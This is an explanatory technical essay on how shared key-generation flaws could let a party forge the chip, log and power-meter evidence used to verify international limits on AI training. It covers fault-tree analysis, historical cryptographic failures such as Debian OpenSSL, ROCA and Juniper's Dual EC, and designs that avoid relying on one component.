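Suppose an AI chip, a log server and a power meter come from three companies in different countries, but all three generate keys with the same module, which has only 2^32 possible seeds. At 50,000 keys a second, the prover can calculate every possible key in about a day and find the private keys of all three devices.

The prover has 1,000 AI chips, which provide 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days. It declares 480,000 hours of permitted work and says the chips were idle for the rest, but they spent the other 240,000 hours training a banned model. Each chip draws 0.7 kilowatts when busy and 0.1 when idle, so the chips would have used 360,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity if the declaration were true. They actually used 504,000.

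The devices record all of this correctly, but their reports travel over the prover's network, where the prover replaces them with forged ones. The table shows what the verifier would find.

| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates of the three devices | Valid | The forger uses the devices' own keys |
| Chips' signed job counts against the log | Agree | The forger signed both |
| Hash links within the log | Agree | The forger calculated them from the false entries |
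| Log against the signed power readings | Agree | Both match 360,000 kilowatt-hours |
| Hashes the verifier already holds | Agree | The forger left earlier entries alone |
| Rerunning randomly chosen jobs | Agree | The declared jobs really happened |
| Separate meter on the supply cable, read in person | Disagrees | It shows 144,000 kilowatt-hours more |
| Unannounced visit | May reveal the training | The chips are busy when the log shows them idle |
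| Interviews and in-person whistleblower reports | May reveal the training | Some staff know about it |

Two of the checks that agree, the stored hashes and the reruns, don't depend on the module. The prover passes both by leaving the old entries unchanged and declaring only work that really happened.

The separate meter works because the verifier can trust it without a signature. An inspector can compare the meter's scratches with earlier photographs, check that no other cable supplies the chips, and write down the reading. If the verifier relied on the electricity company's figures, the prover's government might be able to falsify them. If the meter sent its readings over the prover's network, it would need a key, and the verifier would have to know where that key came from.

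A physical limit on the connections between chips would also survive a shared cryptographic flaw. Scher and Thiergart describe letting 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but giving the group only a slow connection to the outside. That connection would be fast enough for a chatbot's answers but too slow for the data that chips exchange when they train a large model together. Forged logs would not make the connection faster, although inspectors would still have to check that nobody had added another cable.

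## Mapping shared dependencies and calculating their effect

If an AI chip, a log server and a power meter all use the same faulty key generator, a prover can forge the evidence from all three. A verifier can look for such a component before relying on the devices. The usual method is to draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the outcome the verifier fears, in this case accepting a false claim, and works backwards to everything that could cause it.

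### Working backwards from a false claim

The verifier lists every signature it would check before accepting the claim. For each one, it asks which key made the signature, which device generated that key, which library and version the device used, where the randomness came from, and who certified the key. The table gives invented answers for the three devices.

| Question | AI chip's report | Log | Power reading |
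|---|---|---|---|
| Which key signed it? | Attestation key | Log key | Meter key |
| Which device generated the key? | Chip | Log server | Meter |
| Which library and version? | KeyMod 2.1 | KeyMod 2.1 | KeyMod 2.1 |
| Which entropy source? | Chip's noise circuit | Server's processor | Meter's noise circuit |
| Which issuer? | Chip maker | Server maker | Meter maker |

If KeyMod 2.1 reduces all the randomness it receives to a 32-bit seed, the three devices share a weakness that good noise circuits can't fix. A verifier who compared only the makers, noise circuits and issuers would miss it and conclude that the devices were independent. The exact version also matters, because Debian's OpenSSL package had a bug that the original OpenSSL did not.

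The map should also cover the verifier's own equipment. If one program checks all the signatures and a bug makes it accept invalid ones, every layer fails even though all the keys are sound.

### Minimal cut sets

Let *C*, *L* and *S* stand for faults that let the prover forge only the chip's reports, only the log, or only the sensor's power readings. Let *K* stand for a fault in KeyMod. The false claim succeeds if the prover can forge all three kinds of evidence:

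(*C* or *K*) and (*L* or *K*) and (*S* or *K*)

If *K* occurs, all three brackets are true. Otherwise, *C*, *L* and *S* must all occur. The expression therefore simplifies to

*K* or (*C* and *L* and *S*)

A cut set is a set of failures that together defeat the system. A cut set is minimal if removing any one of its failures would let the system survive. This tree has two minimal cut sets, {*K*} and {*C*, *L*, *S*}. The set {*K*, *C*} also defeats the system, but it isn't minimal because *K* alone is enough.

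Suppose the log server and the meter also share a certificate issuer. If the issuer's key is weak (*I*), the prover can certify false keys for both devices, but still has to forge the chip's reports. That adds a third minimal cut set, {*C*, *I*}.

Cut sets with only one member deserve attention first, because no other layer has to fail. In this example, adding a second power meter that an inspector reads in person would remove the single-member cut set, since the prover would then have to defeat both KeyMod and that meter.

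### How much a shared cause matters

Suppose a shared cause has probability *q* and defeats all *n* layers whenever it occurs. When it doesn't occur, the layers can still fail separately, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on. The chance that all of them fail is

*P* = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

As a hypothetical example, suppose three independent layers each miss a violation 5% of the time. All three then miss it 0.0125% of the time, or once in 8,000. If there is also a 1% probability of a shared cause that makes all three fail, the probability *P* that they all miss the violation is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125, or about 1.01%, which is about 81 times higher.

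If the shared cause breaks only two of the three layers, the third must still fail on its own. The chance that all three fail is then 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.000125, or about 0.062%, which is about five times the chance if failures were independent.

The formula also helps a verifier decide what to improve.

| Change to the system with a 1% shared cause | Chance that every layer misses |
|---|---|
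| No change | 1.01% |
| Reduce each layer's own failure rate from 5% to 1% | 1.00% |
| Add a fourth layer that uses the same generator | 1.00% |
| Give one of the three layers a different generator | 0.062% |
| Add a fourth layer that does not use the generator | 0.051% |

The last two rows assume that the changed or added layer still fails 5% of the time, including failures caused by any fault in its own generator.

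More frequent checks don't help much either, because a flawed generator lets the prover forge every month's evidence. The chance of getting away with a year of cheating is still about 1%. If the layers failed independently every month, the prover would have to evade detection twelve times in a row, with a 1 in 8,000 chance each time.

### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers have a simple way to estimate the effect of shared causes, called the beta-factor model. *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that it divides a component's total failure probability, *p*, into two parts:

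*p* = (1 − *β*) × *p* + *β* × *p*

The first part covers failures of one component alone. The second covers failures of the whole group at once, so *β* × *p* corresponds to *q* in the earlier formula.

Reactor operators can estimate such fractions from decades of failure reports. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) uses US data from 1997 to 2015 to calculate starting values for many kinds of component. About 2% of failures in groups of two involved both components through a shared cause, and about 0.5% of failures in groups of three involved all three. Estimates from 1991 to 2005 were roughly twice as high.

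With a *β* of 0.5% and a failure probability of 5%, all three layers in the example would fail together about 0.037% of the time. That is three times the figure for independent layers, instead of 81 times. The model omits causes that affect only two of the three layers, and the NRC uses a more detailed model for its reactor studies. The handbook still describes the beta factor as useful when data are scarce.

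Values of *β* from reactors would badly understate the danger from faulty key-generation code, because pumps often fail one at a time, for instance through wear, while every copy of a program contains the same mistake. Every RSA key that Infineon's library generated had the ROCA flaw, so *β* for that fault was effectively 100% among devices that used the library.

The NRC's experience is more useful for deciding which components belong together. The handbook warns that "a different manufacturer does not necessarily constitute a different design". It also describes a 1998 case at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee, which drove some pumps with electric motors and others with steam turbines so that they would not fail together. Both kinds had similar packing, the material that seals the shaft, and failed because of it.

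According to the handbook, NRC models normally include shared causes only among similar components in the same system, partly because the data are organised that way. They leave out causes that affect different systems at once, which makes the results too optimistic. An AI verifier who followed the same practice might study the chips, log servers and meters separately and miss that they share a key generator.

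### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The formula assumes that layers fail independently, apart from the shared cause. Some software engineers once made this assumption about programs written by separate teams. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the answer that most versions give.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a test in which 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. After each program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a program that had been through several million tests.

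Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed less than 1% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on only about 127. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Some students made the same mistake. A program could check whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The students' different backgrounds didn't prevent shared faults, since the ones the researchers analysed occurred at both universities.

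Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several former students blamed the result on casual development, inexperienced programmers and too little testing. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed far less often than those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were available. The critics had counted identical faults, but Knight and Leveson pointed out that different faults can also make programs fail on the same input. Meanwhile, a NASA study of 20 programs, which one of the critics had worked on, had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

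Knight and Leveson claimed only that the programs did not fail independently on their problem, not that multiple versions were useless. In their experiment, an average group of three programs failed about 17 times less often than an average single program. If failures had been independent, the group would have failed several hundred times less often.

Separately written key generators are therefore better for a verifier than copies of one generator, but the verifier can't simply multiply their failure probabilities, because the developers may follow the same faulty standard or take the same shortcut. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with multiple versions again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write. If one model writes all the versions, however, that model becomes another shared dependency.

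### Why *q* is hard to estimate

Reactor operators can count pump failures, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's database contains 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021. Nobody appears to have compiled a comparable record for key generators.

General records of software flaws are a poor substitute. Blessing and colleagues collected 312 vulnerabilities published between 2010 and 2020 in eight cryptographic libraries. Only 27.2% were cryptographic, a category much broader than weak keys. They also cite an earlier study of 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities, in which only 17% came from the libraries' own code and most came from programs that misused a library. A count of library flaws would therefore miss faults like eMudhra's, which arose in a script.

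A library's age also affects its record of reported flaws. For the libraries with usable dates, Blessing and colleagues found that the median vulnerability was exploitable for 4.18 years before a patch came out. A module in use for two years without a reported flaw may be too new for anyone to have found one.

Testing can't establish independence either. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. The problem is worse for key generators, because testing one design a million times reveals little about how often other designs are flawed. Showing with 95% confidence that two designs share a flaw less than once in 10,000 cases would require testing about 30,000 pairs of designs and finding no shared flaw in any pair, and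 far fewer independent designs exist.

Even without a good estimate of *q*, the formula shows how small it would have to be for the shared cause not to dominate. In the three-layer example, the shared cause contributes more to *P* than separate failures of all three layers unless *q* is below about 1 in 8,000. At a *q* of just 0.1%, *P* would be nine times the independent figure. No verifier could establish such a low value from the evidence available, so it is safer to change the design until a flaw in one generator cannot defeat every layer.

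### When an opponent looks for the flaw

A probability of 1% may be reasonable for someone who picks a generator without knowing whether it is flawed. A prover that has already found a flaw knows that the forgery will work. If the prover helps choose the equipment, it can examine many generators and argue for one it can break. It might also plant a flaw.

A verifier should therefore also rank the cut sets by how much money and time and how many people the prover would need to carry out each one. Suppose that defeating *C*, *L* and *S* separately means opening chips, bribing an administrator and tampering with a meter. Defeating KeyMod takes about a day of computing. The attack on KeyMod is the greater danger, even if an accidental flaw in KeyMod seemed unlikely when the verifier approved it.

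#### Dual EC in Juniper's products

Companies and the US government used Juniper Networks' NetScreen devices to run private networks (VPNs). In 2008, Juniper added a random number generator called Dual EC to the devices' operating system, ScreenOS. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs what happened from old versions of the software.

Dual EC uses two public points on an elliptic curve, *G* and *Q*. It multiplies *Q* by its secret internal number, *s*, and outputs most of the first coordinate of the resulting point. It takes its next internal number from *s* × *G*. This is secure as long as nobody knows the number *d* for which *G* = *d* × *Q*. Anyone who knows *d* can use the output to recover *s* × *Q*, multiply it by *d* to get *s* × *G*, and predict all the generator's later output.

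Whoever chooses *Q* can choose it so that they know *d*. NIST had published its own *Q*, but Juniper used a different one and has never explained where it came from. In or before 2012, an unknown intruder changed Juniper's source code and replaced *Q* again. The intruder also changed the expected result of the generator's self-test, so the test still passed.

Juniper said in 2013 that Dual EC only supplied input to a second generator, X9.31, which would have hidden the output an attacker needed. A fault tree based on that description would show that an attacker had to defeat both generators. But the code for the two generators shared a loop counter. Running Dual EC set the counter to its final value, so the loop that should have run X9.31 never ran. The FIPS certificate for ScreenOS named X9.31 as its generator, and the testing laboratory had missed the fault.

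ScreenOS sent a nonce unencrypted at the start of a VPN connection, and the same 2008 release lengthened it from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs at least 26 bytes of Dual EC output from one point. The longer nonce supplied 30, leaving only 65,536 possible values for the two missing bytes. Checkoway and colleagues bought a device, installed a *Q* for which they knew *d*, and decrypted connections using only recorded traffic.

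Juniper disclosed the unauthorised change in December 2015, more than three years after the first affected release. Its first fix restored its earlier *Q*, and it agreed to remove Dual EC only after press coverage of the researchers' results. No test of the random numbers could have revealed the substitution, because output made with either *Q* looks the same to anyone who doesn't know *d*. When mapping dependencies, the verifier therefore needs to know not just the library's name but also which constants the generator uses, who chose them, and whether the documented safeguards actually run.

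### Finding out which generator made a key

A certificate lists the signature algorithm and the issuer, but normally not the generator that made the key. Comparing two certificates for ECDSA keys on the P-384 curve therefore won't normally show whether both keys came from the same library.

Product names can also mislead, as they did with Infineon's chips. CRoCS advised that the only reliable way to check a device was to generate an RSA key pair on it and test the public key. LibreSSL and BoringSSL are separate projects that grew out of OpenSSL, so a software inventory could list all three as different libraries even though they share old code.

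Patterns in RSA public keys can identify the library that likely made a key, and can also show how widely a library is used. OpenSSL's large moduli never leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, while about half of those made without its rule for choosing primes do. If 10% of the keys in a large collection leave a remainder of 2, those keys came from other libraries, which probably also made a similar number that leave 1. OpenSSL, or code with the same rule, therefore made about 80% of the collection. Comparing several patterns at once can distinguish more libraries.

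Security certificates can also help reveal shared dependencies. The Common Criteria report on a smart card often cites the certificate of the chip inside it, and the chip's report may list the cryptographic library. A verifier can follow these references from a card to its library, or from a faulty library to the certified products that use it. Each reference needs checking, because a report may mention a product that the certified one doesn't depend on. This method also misses products without a certificate.

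Neither method would reveal enough about the keys that matter most for AI chips. NVIDIA's attestation uses elliptic-curve keys, and a properly generated elliptic-curve public key does not show which library generated it. A chip's certification report, if it has one, may also omit the code that loaded the chip's identity key at the factory. The verifier would need the manufacturer's build and production records and a way to confirm that those records describe the chips it received.

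## Generating keys without relying on one component

A verifier often can't establish which generator made a device's key, but it can ask for a key that stays secret even if one generator is faulty. The simplest way to make such a key is to combine random values from two sources.

### Combining two sources

Engineers often combine values with exclusive-or (XOR), which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ. Suppose a good source produces 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often, and a broken one always produces 10. Combining the good source's values with 10 gives 10, 11, 00 and 01. All four are still equally likely, so an attacker who knows the broken source's output learns nothing about the result.

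Two sources combined with XOR must be independent. If the second copies the first, every pair of bits matches and the result is all zeros. XOR also can't create unpredictability. Two sources with 15 bits of entropy each give at most 30 bits, or about a billion values, which one computer can search.

Where the sources of randomness are combined also matters. More good sources would not have helped OpenSSL on Debian, because `RAND_add` discarded whatever it received, and they would not have fixed the way Infineon's library generated primes.

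### Committing before revealing

When two rivals each supply a value and the values are combined, whoever goes second can choose the result. If the prover supplies 0110, a verifier who wants 1111 only has to supply 1001.

To prevent this, the two sides first exchange commitments to their values, like those described earlier for hidden records, and reveal the values only after both commitments have arrived. Each side should also include its own name in the hash. Otherwise one side could copy the other's commitment, wait for the other to reveal its value, and then repeat it, which would make the XOR all zeros.

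Whoever reveals last already knows the result, so they can refuse to reveal and blame a technical fault. In the earlier example of a log with ten false entries among 1,000, the prover had an 11% chance that 200 random reruns would miss all ten. If the two sides start again after every refusal, being able to refuse once raises that chance to about 20%, and being able to refuse five times raises it to about half. An agreement could address this by counting a refusal as a failed inspection. Refusals are less useful for controlling a key, since forcing 40 of its bits to chosen values would take about a trillion attempts.

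### Proving that a key includes outside randomness

After both sides commit and reveal, they both know the combined value. That is fine for choosing inspections, but a private key must stay secret even from a party that helped make it. The device therefore has to mix in the outsider's randomness privately and then prove that it did.

*RSA Key Generation with Verifiable Randomness* (Juels and Guajardo, 2002) describes a way to do this for RSA. *Ensuring High-Quality Randomness in Cryptographic Key Generation* (Corrigan-Gibbs, Boneh and colleagues, 2013) describes a faster method that also covers DSA and ECDSA. The device contacts an entropy authority, a server with its own source of randomness. The steps below use the small DSA example from earlier, in which public keys are powers of 9 modulo 23, which repeat after 11 values.

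1. The device chooses a secret number, 4, and sends the authority a commitment to it.
2. The authority chooses a random number, 5, and sends it to the device.
3. The device adds the two numbers to get its private key, 9. It sends the authority the public key, 9^9 mod 23 = 2, and a proof that it added them.
4. The authority checks the proof and signs the public key.

The proof works because 9^9 = 9^4 × 9^5. Dividing the public key by 9^5 must therefore leave 9 raised to the number the device committed to. The device shows this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the authority without revealing the 4.

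RSA is harder because both secret numbers must be prime. The device commits to two numbers, *x* and *y*, and the authority replies with *x*′ and *y*′. The device then looks for a prime *p* slightly above *x* + *x*′ and a prime *q* slightly above *y* + *y*′, and proves that *N* is their product. Each prime can be at most about 65,000 above its sum, because without a limit the device could choose primes far enough away to cancel out the authority's numbers.

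Outsiders can't predict the private key if either the device or the authority chose its numbers well. Even a dishonest authority learns nothing useful about the key if the device has good randomness. If the device's randomness is poor, the authority can guess the device's number, add its own and calculate the private key. An eavesdropper on their first exchange can do the same, so Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues assume that nobody is listening to it.

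In an AI agreement, a verifier who ran the only authority might therefore be able to forge the prover's evidence. The team also describes a version with several authorities, in which the device adds a number from each. If the prover and the verifier each ran one, neither could calculate the key alone. Each would still need a private connection to the device, such as a cable at the factory, because a device without randomness can't set up a secure encrypted link.

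In tests on a $70 home router, the protocol increased the time needed to generate a 2,048-bit RSA key from 51 to 104 seconds, and an ECDSA key from 0.35 to 1.5 seconds. On a laptop, the RSA key took about two seconds. The delay occurs only once per key.

The team estimated that the older protocol would have taken the router more than 40 minutes. Juels and Guajardo considered more hostile devices, including one whose owner deliberately creates a weak key to disown signatures later. A prover might well try this. The faster protocol also prevents a device from getting a signature on a key with too little entropy, but it doesn't check that *p* and *q* are prime. Neither protocol can stop an owner who has the private key from publishing it.

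#### Debian and ROCA

The 2013 protocol would have prevented Debian's weak keys, even though the device's own number had only 32,768 possible values. The device adds the authority's number directly to its private key, so the authority's number doesn't pass through the faulty pool. A program that left out the addition would have failed the proof. But the protocol covers only key generation. An affected machine would still have used guessable nonces, and could have exposed its new DSA key the first time it signed.

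The protocol appeared four years before ROCA became public, but its limit on how far a prime can be from a random starting point would have blocked Infineon's formula too. For 2,048-bit keys, only about one number in 2^715 leaves a remainder that the formula allows, so a chip searching 65,000 numbers would practically never find one. The authority would have refused to sign the keys unless Infineon chose primes another way.

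eMudhra's one-byte keys would have failed as well if browsers or other issuers had required an authority's signature. The modules could have obtained signatures for the good keys they generated first, but not for the keys that the script left behind.

Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues rejected the easier approach of keeping a database of public keys and telling devices to try again if their key is already taken. This would remove the duplicates that reveal a bad generator, but an attacker could still replay the generator and find the keys.

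Later work has extended the approach beyond RSA and DSA. *Public-Key Generation with Verifiable Randomness*, by Blazy, Towa and Vergnaud, gives a general protocol for proving that a device followed a prescribed key-generation procedure with true randomness, and cites ROCA as one reason such proofs are needed. But the prescribed procedure must itself be sound, because even a perfect proof that a chip had followed Infineon's formula would have certified a weak key.

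### Splitting a key among chips

Even a well-made key is at risk if the chip that holds it leaks. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) describes Myst, a prototype that avoids relying on any one chip. It divides a private key among chips from different makers, so no chip ever holds the whole key. Two members of the team, Švenda and Dusan Klinec, also helped discover ROCA.

Each chip chooses a secret share and calculates a public share from it. The chips exchange hashes of their public shares before revealing the shares themselves, so no chip can choose its share based on the others. Combining the public shares gives one ordinary public key. To sign a document, each chip produces part of a signature, and a host computer adds the parts together.

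This is easy with Schnorr signatures, a relative of DSA, because they need only multiplication and subtraction. Each chip calculates

*s* = *k* − *e* × *x*

where *x* is its secret share, *k* is its nonce, and *e* is a hash that depends on the document and the combined nonces. Suppose *e* = 4. With the same small numbers as before, three chips might produce these values:

| Chip | Secret share *x* | Public share, 9^*x* mod 23 | Nonce *k* | Signature part *s*, mod 11 |
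|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 9 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Combined | 6, which no chip calculates | 16 × 8 × 2 mod 23 = 3 | 1, which no chip calculates | 10 |

Anyone can check the signature by calculating 9^10 × 3^4 mod 23. The result is 9, which matches 9 raised to the combined nonce. A forger who knew the shares of chips A and B would still need chip C's share.

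The prototype had 120 smart cards on a circuit board in 40 groups of three, each with cards from different manufacturers. A group took about 0.3 seconds longer than a single card to generate a key. Signing took about half a second regardless of group size, plus a 0.17-second preparatory step that the team ran in advance. Together, the 40 groups produced 77 signatures a second, which is fast enough for signing firmware or hourly log summaries but too slow for signing every packet that a network tap copies.

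Myst is secure only if at least one chip in each group is sound and does not cooperate with the others. Whoever writes the cards' software and chooses the cards must also be trustworthy. All the cards ran the same program, so a mistake in it could weaken every share. Mavroudis and colleagues suggest audits and public source code as protection.

If every chip must take part, any one of them can block a signature by not doing so. Requiring only two chips out of three would keep the system working without the third, but then two bad chips could forge signatures. If an AI monitor had one chip chosen by the prover and another by the verifier, requiring both would be better, because a missing signature is easier to notice than a forged one.

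### Requiring two signatures

Splitting a key still leaves all the chips relying on one signature algorithm. A verifier could instead require two complete signatures on every report, made with separate keys, libraries and algorithms, so that a forger would have to break both. One could use ECDSA and the other ML-DSA, a newer NIST standard designed to resist quantum computers.

The two signatures are independent only if their keys are. On an affected Debian machine, the RSA and DSA keys were both guessable because they came from the same flawed generator. The checking program must also require both signatures. If it accepts either one, a forger can attack whichever algorithm is easier to break, so adding the second signature makes the system weaker.

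Software that already supports the algorithm can check a split-key signature, because the signature looks like any other. Two signatures made with different algorithms take more storage, need two certificates and require changes to the checking software, but they protect against a mathematical discovery that breaks one of the algorithms.

#### The attack on HAWK

An AI model made such a discovery in 2026. HAWK, a signature algorithm designed to resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition. The Hacker News (2026) reports that NIST chose it in May as one of nine candidates for the third round. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack on HAWK. Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing.

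HAWK hides its private key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Other researchers had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would let an attacker work in about half as many dimensions, but nobody knew how to find one. Mythos found a symmetry that an attacker can recover from the public key. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis describe using it to recover a HAWK-256 private key in a few hours on one server.

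| Version | Estimated operations before | Operations with the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

HAWK-256 was a small version published as a target for attackers, and nobody had deployed any version of HAWK. The two larger versions, which the designers meant for real use, are still impractical to attack this way. But they are far weaker than intended, and doubling the key size to compensate would remove much of HAWK's appeal. A separate paper, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026), describes an attack that would scale far better to large keys if four unproven mathematical assumptions hold.

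The attack on HAWK doesn't carry over to other lattice schemes, but in November Anthropic published a new quantum attack on the type of lattice problem behind ML-DSA. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest version of ML-DSA. The panel still encouraged people to combine schemes "based on different mathematical foundations" and urged NIST to standardise more varied designs, even if they are less efficient.

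Much of the web's encryption already combines two algorithms. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that about 70% of browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare uses a lattice-based standard, usually paired with an older algorithm. For signatures, pairing ML-DSA with ECDSA protects against either a large quantum computer that could break ECDSA or a new mathematical idea that could break ML-DSA. Two lattice-based signatures would give less protection, because one idea might break both.

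### Choosing nonces for signatures

A well-generated signing key can still leak if the device using it chooses its nonces badly. Pornin's deterministic method calculates the nonce from the private key and the document's hash, so a broken random number generator can't make it guessable. This method would have protected well-generated DSA keys used on Debian machines with the OpenSSL bug.

The drawback is that signing the same document twice uses the same nonce. Normally this is harmless, because the two signatures are identical. But someone with physical access to the chip can disturb its power supply during the second signing and change the hash after the chip has calculated the nonce. In the earlier example, *h* = 2 and *k* = 3 gave *s* = 5. If the disturbance changes *h* to 3, the chip produces *s* = 9 with the same nonce. The attacker can then calculate, modulo 11,

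*k* = (2 − 3) / (5 − 9) = 1/4 = 3

and obtain the private key from *k*. On a real chip the attacker wouldn't know the altered hash, but if only one bit had changed, there would be just a few hundred possibilities to try.

A hedged nonce is computed from fresh randomness, the private key and the document's hash. If the random number generator works, each signature gets a different nonce, so the attack above fails. The nonce is still as unpredictable as a deterministic one if the generator breaks.

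| Problem | Purely random nonce | Deterministic nonce | Hedged nonce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable random number generator | Key exposed | Safe | Safe |
| Disturbance while signing the same document again | Safe | Key may be exposed | Safe while the generator works |
| Chip leaks the nonce through timing, as in EUCLEAK | Key exposed | Key exposed | Key exposed |
| Private key already weak | Forgery possible | Forgery possible | Forgery possible |

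Hedging is usually the best choice for a chip or sensor that the prover holds, although its random part could carry the hidden messages described earlier. Myst needs a different rule because its chips sign jointly. If a chip used one nonce with two different values of *e*, anyone who saw both signature parts could calculate its share of the private key. Each chip therefore makes its nonces from a secret and a counter, and will not sign twice with the same counter value.

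### Does more variety make a system safer?

As with the chip designs compared earlier, using more libraries makes it more likely that at least one has a serious flaw, but less likely that all of them do. A second library helps against flaws that make keys guessable, provided a forger needs the keys from both libraries. But if a flaw lets an intruder take over the device, a flaw in either library is enough, so adding a second library as buggy as the first roughly doubles the risk.

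The components may also be less varied than they look. Mavroudis and colleagues list Infineon among the possible chip suppliers for a varied group, but Gemalto's cards also had Infineon chips, so a buyer who chose one card from each company could get the same chip twice. Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs can share mistakes too.

The program that combines the parts is a new shared dependency. Juniper connected two generators, but the second never ran because of a shared loop counter. In a system with two signatures, a bug in the checking program could make it ignore one. Designers therefore need to keep this code short and test it with bad input, such as a report with one forged signature.

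#### One small verified design

The alternative is to put all the effort into one small, open generator design and formally verify it. Formal verification uses a computer-checked proof to show that code matches its specification for every possible input, not just the inputs someone tested. One well-studied generator is also easier for rival states to inspect than five.

Verified cryptography has a good but imperfect record. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* describes HACL*, a library whose 245,000 lines of verified source code produce 135,000 lines for use in other programs. The library has had several bugs in nine years. Some code around it, including 1,800 lines of connecting code, did not come from the verified source.

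Critics have found more serious problems in Cryspen's newer libraries. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities, nine of them in code that the proofs did not cover. One could make a program reuse a nonce after a counter overflowed, and another caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. A flyingpenguin blog post, *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, places the other four in the verified code. Cryspen had written that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), by Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, disputes this. CE Labs is another name for Cryspen.

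The faults inside the proofs matter most here. In February, Symbolic Software (2026) found that Cryspen had described some processor instructions incorrectly, which undermined the proofs for a fast version of ML-DSA. It also found two departures from the NIST standard in the ML-DSA code, both of which Cryspen fixed in March. A later review by Symbolic Software (2026) found that a build system accepted false proofs because it did not check proofs by default.

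These bugs don't make verified code worse than ordinary code. Most of them were outside the proofs, which suggests that the proofs kept many others out. But a proof shows only that code matches its specification, and in ROCA the flaw was in Infineon's formula for generating primes. Code could have been proven to implement that formula correctly and still have produced weak keys. To rule out ROCA, someone would also have had to prove how many different primes the formula could produce. Even then, no proof about software can show that a chip's noise circuit is unpredictable.

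### Matching the method to the component

Using several different implementations is most useful where a forger would have to defeat all of them, while a single verified design suits code that has to be small. A signature check has one right answer, so a verifier can run two separately written checkers and investigate whenever they disagree.

| Component | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
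| AI chip's identity key | One small verified generator, plus randomness from both sides at the factory | The chip makes this key once, so a delay is acceptable |
| Maker's issuing and firmware-signing keys | A key split among chips from different makers | Every device depends on these keys, but they sign rarely |
| Log summaries | Two signatures from different algorithms, libraries and generators | The evidence may have to last for years |
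| Sensors and network taps | A generator that the AI chips don't use, with hedged nonces | These devices have to catch a chip whose reports are forged |
| Choice of inspections | Commitments from both sides, with a penalty for refusing to reveal | Neither side can choose the result |
| Verifier's checking software | A small verified program and a second one to compare with it | A disagreement reveals a bug |

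## Replacing weak keys and reassessing old evidence

Debian repaired its OpenSSL package by restoring one line of code, but keys from the faulty version stayed weak. A private key is a stored number, and new software doesn't change it. The owners of Coldcard wallets had the same problem in 2026. After installing the corrected software, an owner still has to:

1. find every weak key, including copies on machines that never had the flaw
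2. generate new keys with a sound generator
3. get certificates for the new public keys
4. have the issuer revoke the old certificates, which means announcing that nobody should trust them any longer
5. make sure that the software that checks signatures learns of the revocation and rejects the old keys.

Compromised keys can be impossible to identify from public keys alone. The blocklists of Debian keys don't include properly generated DSA keys that leaked because someone used them on an affected machine. A reader recalled in a comment on LWN (2021), a Linux news site, that Debian banned all DSA keys from its own servers for this reason.

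A more recent flaw in PuTTY, a program for remote logins, had the same effect. Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues found in *On the Security of SSH Client Signatures* (2025) that PuTTY calculated its ECDSA nonces from a 512-bit hash. One common curve needs 521-bit nonces, so the top nine bits were always zero. With 58 signatures, an attacker had a better than even chance of calculating the private key. The public key looked normal, so owners had to know whether they had ever signed with PuTTY.

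A signature from the old key isn't enough to certify the new one, because anyone who has calculated the old private key could sign a request to certify a key of their own. Issuers of website certificates avoid this by checking that the applicant controls the website. For a power meter in a data centre, an inspector may have to go to the meter and copy the new public key directly.

### How quickly web servers recovered

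Yilek and colleagues measured how long all this took after Debian's announcement. They listed 59,100 servers that people at the University of California, San Diego had recently contacted over encrypted web connections. Starting on 17 May 2008, four days after the announcement, they connected to each server about once a day for 173 days and recorded its certificate. Of the 51,838 servers that answered at least once, 751 had a weak certificate at some point.

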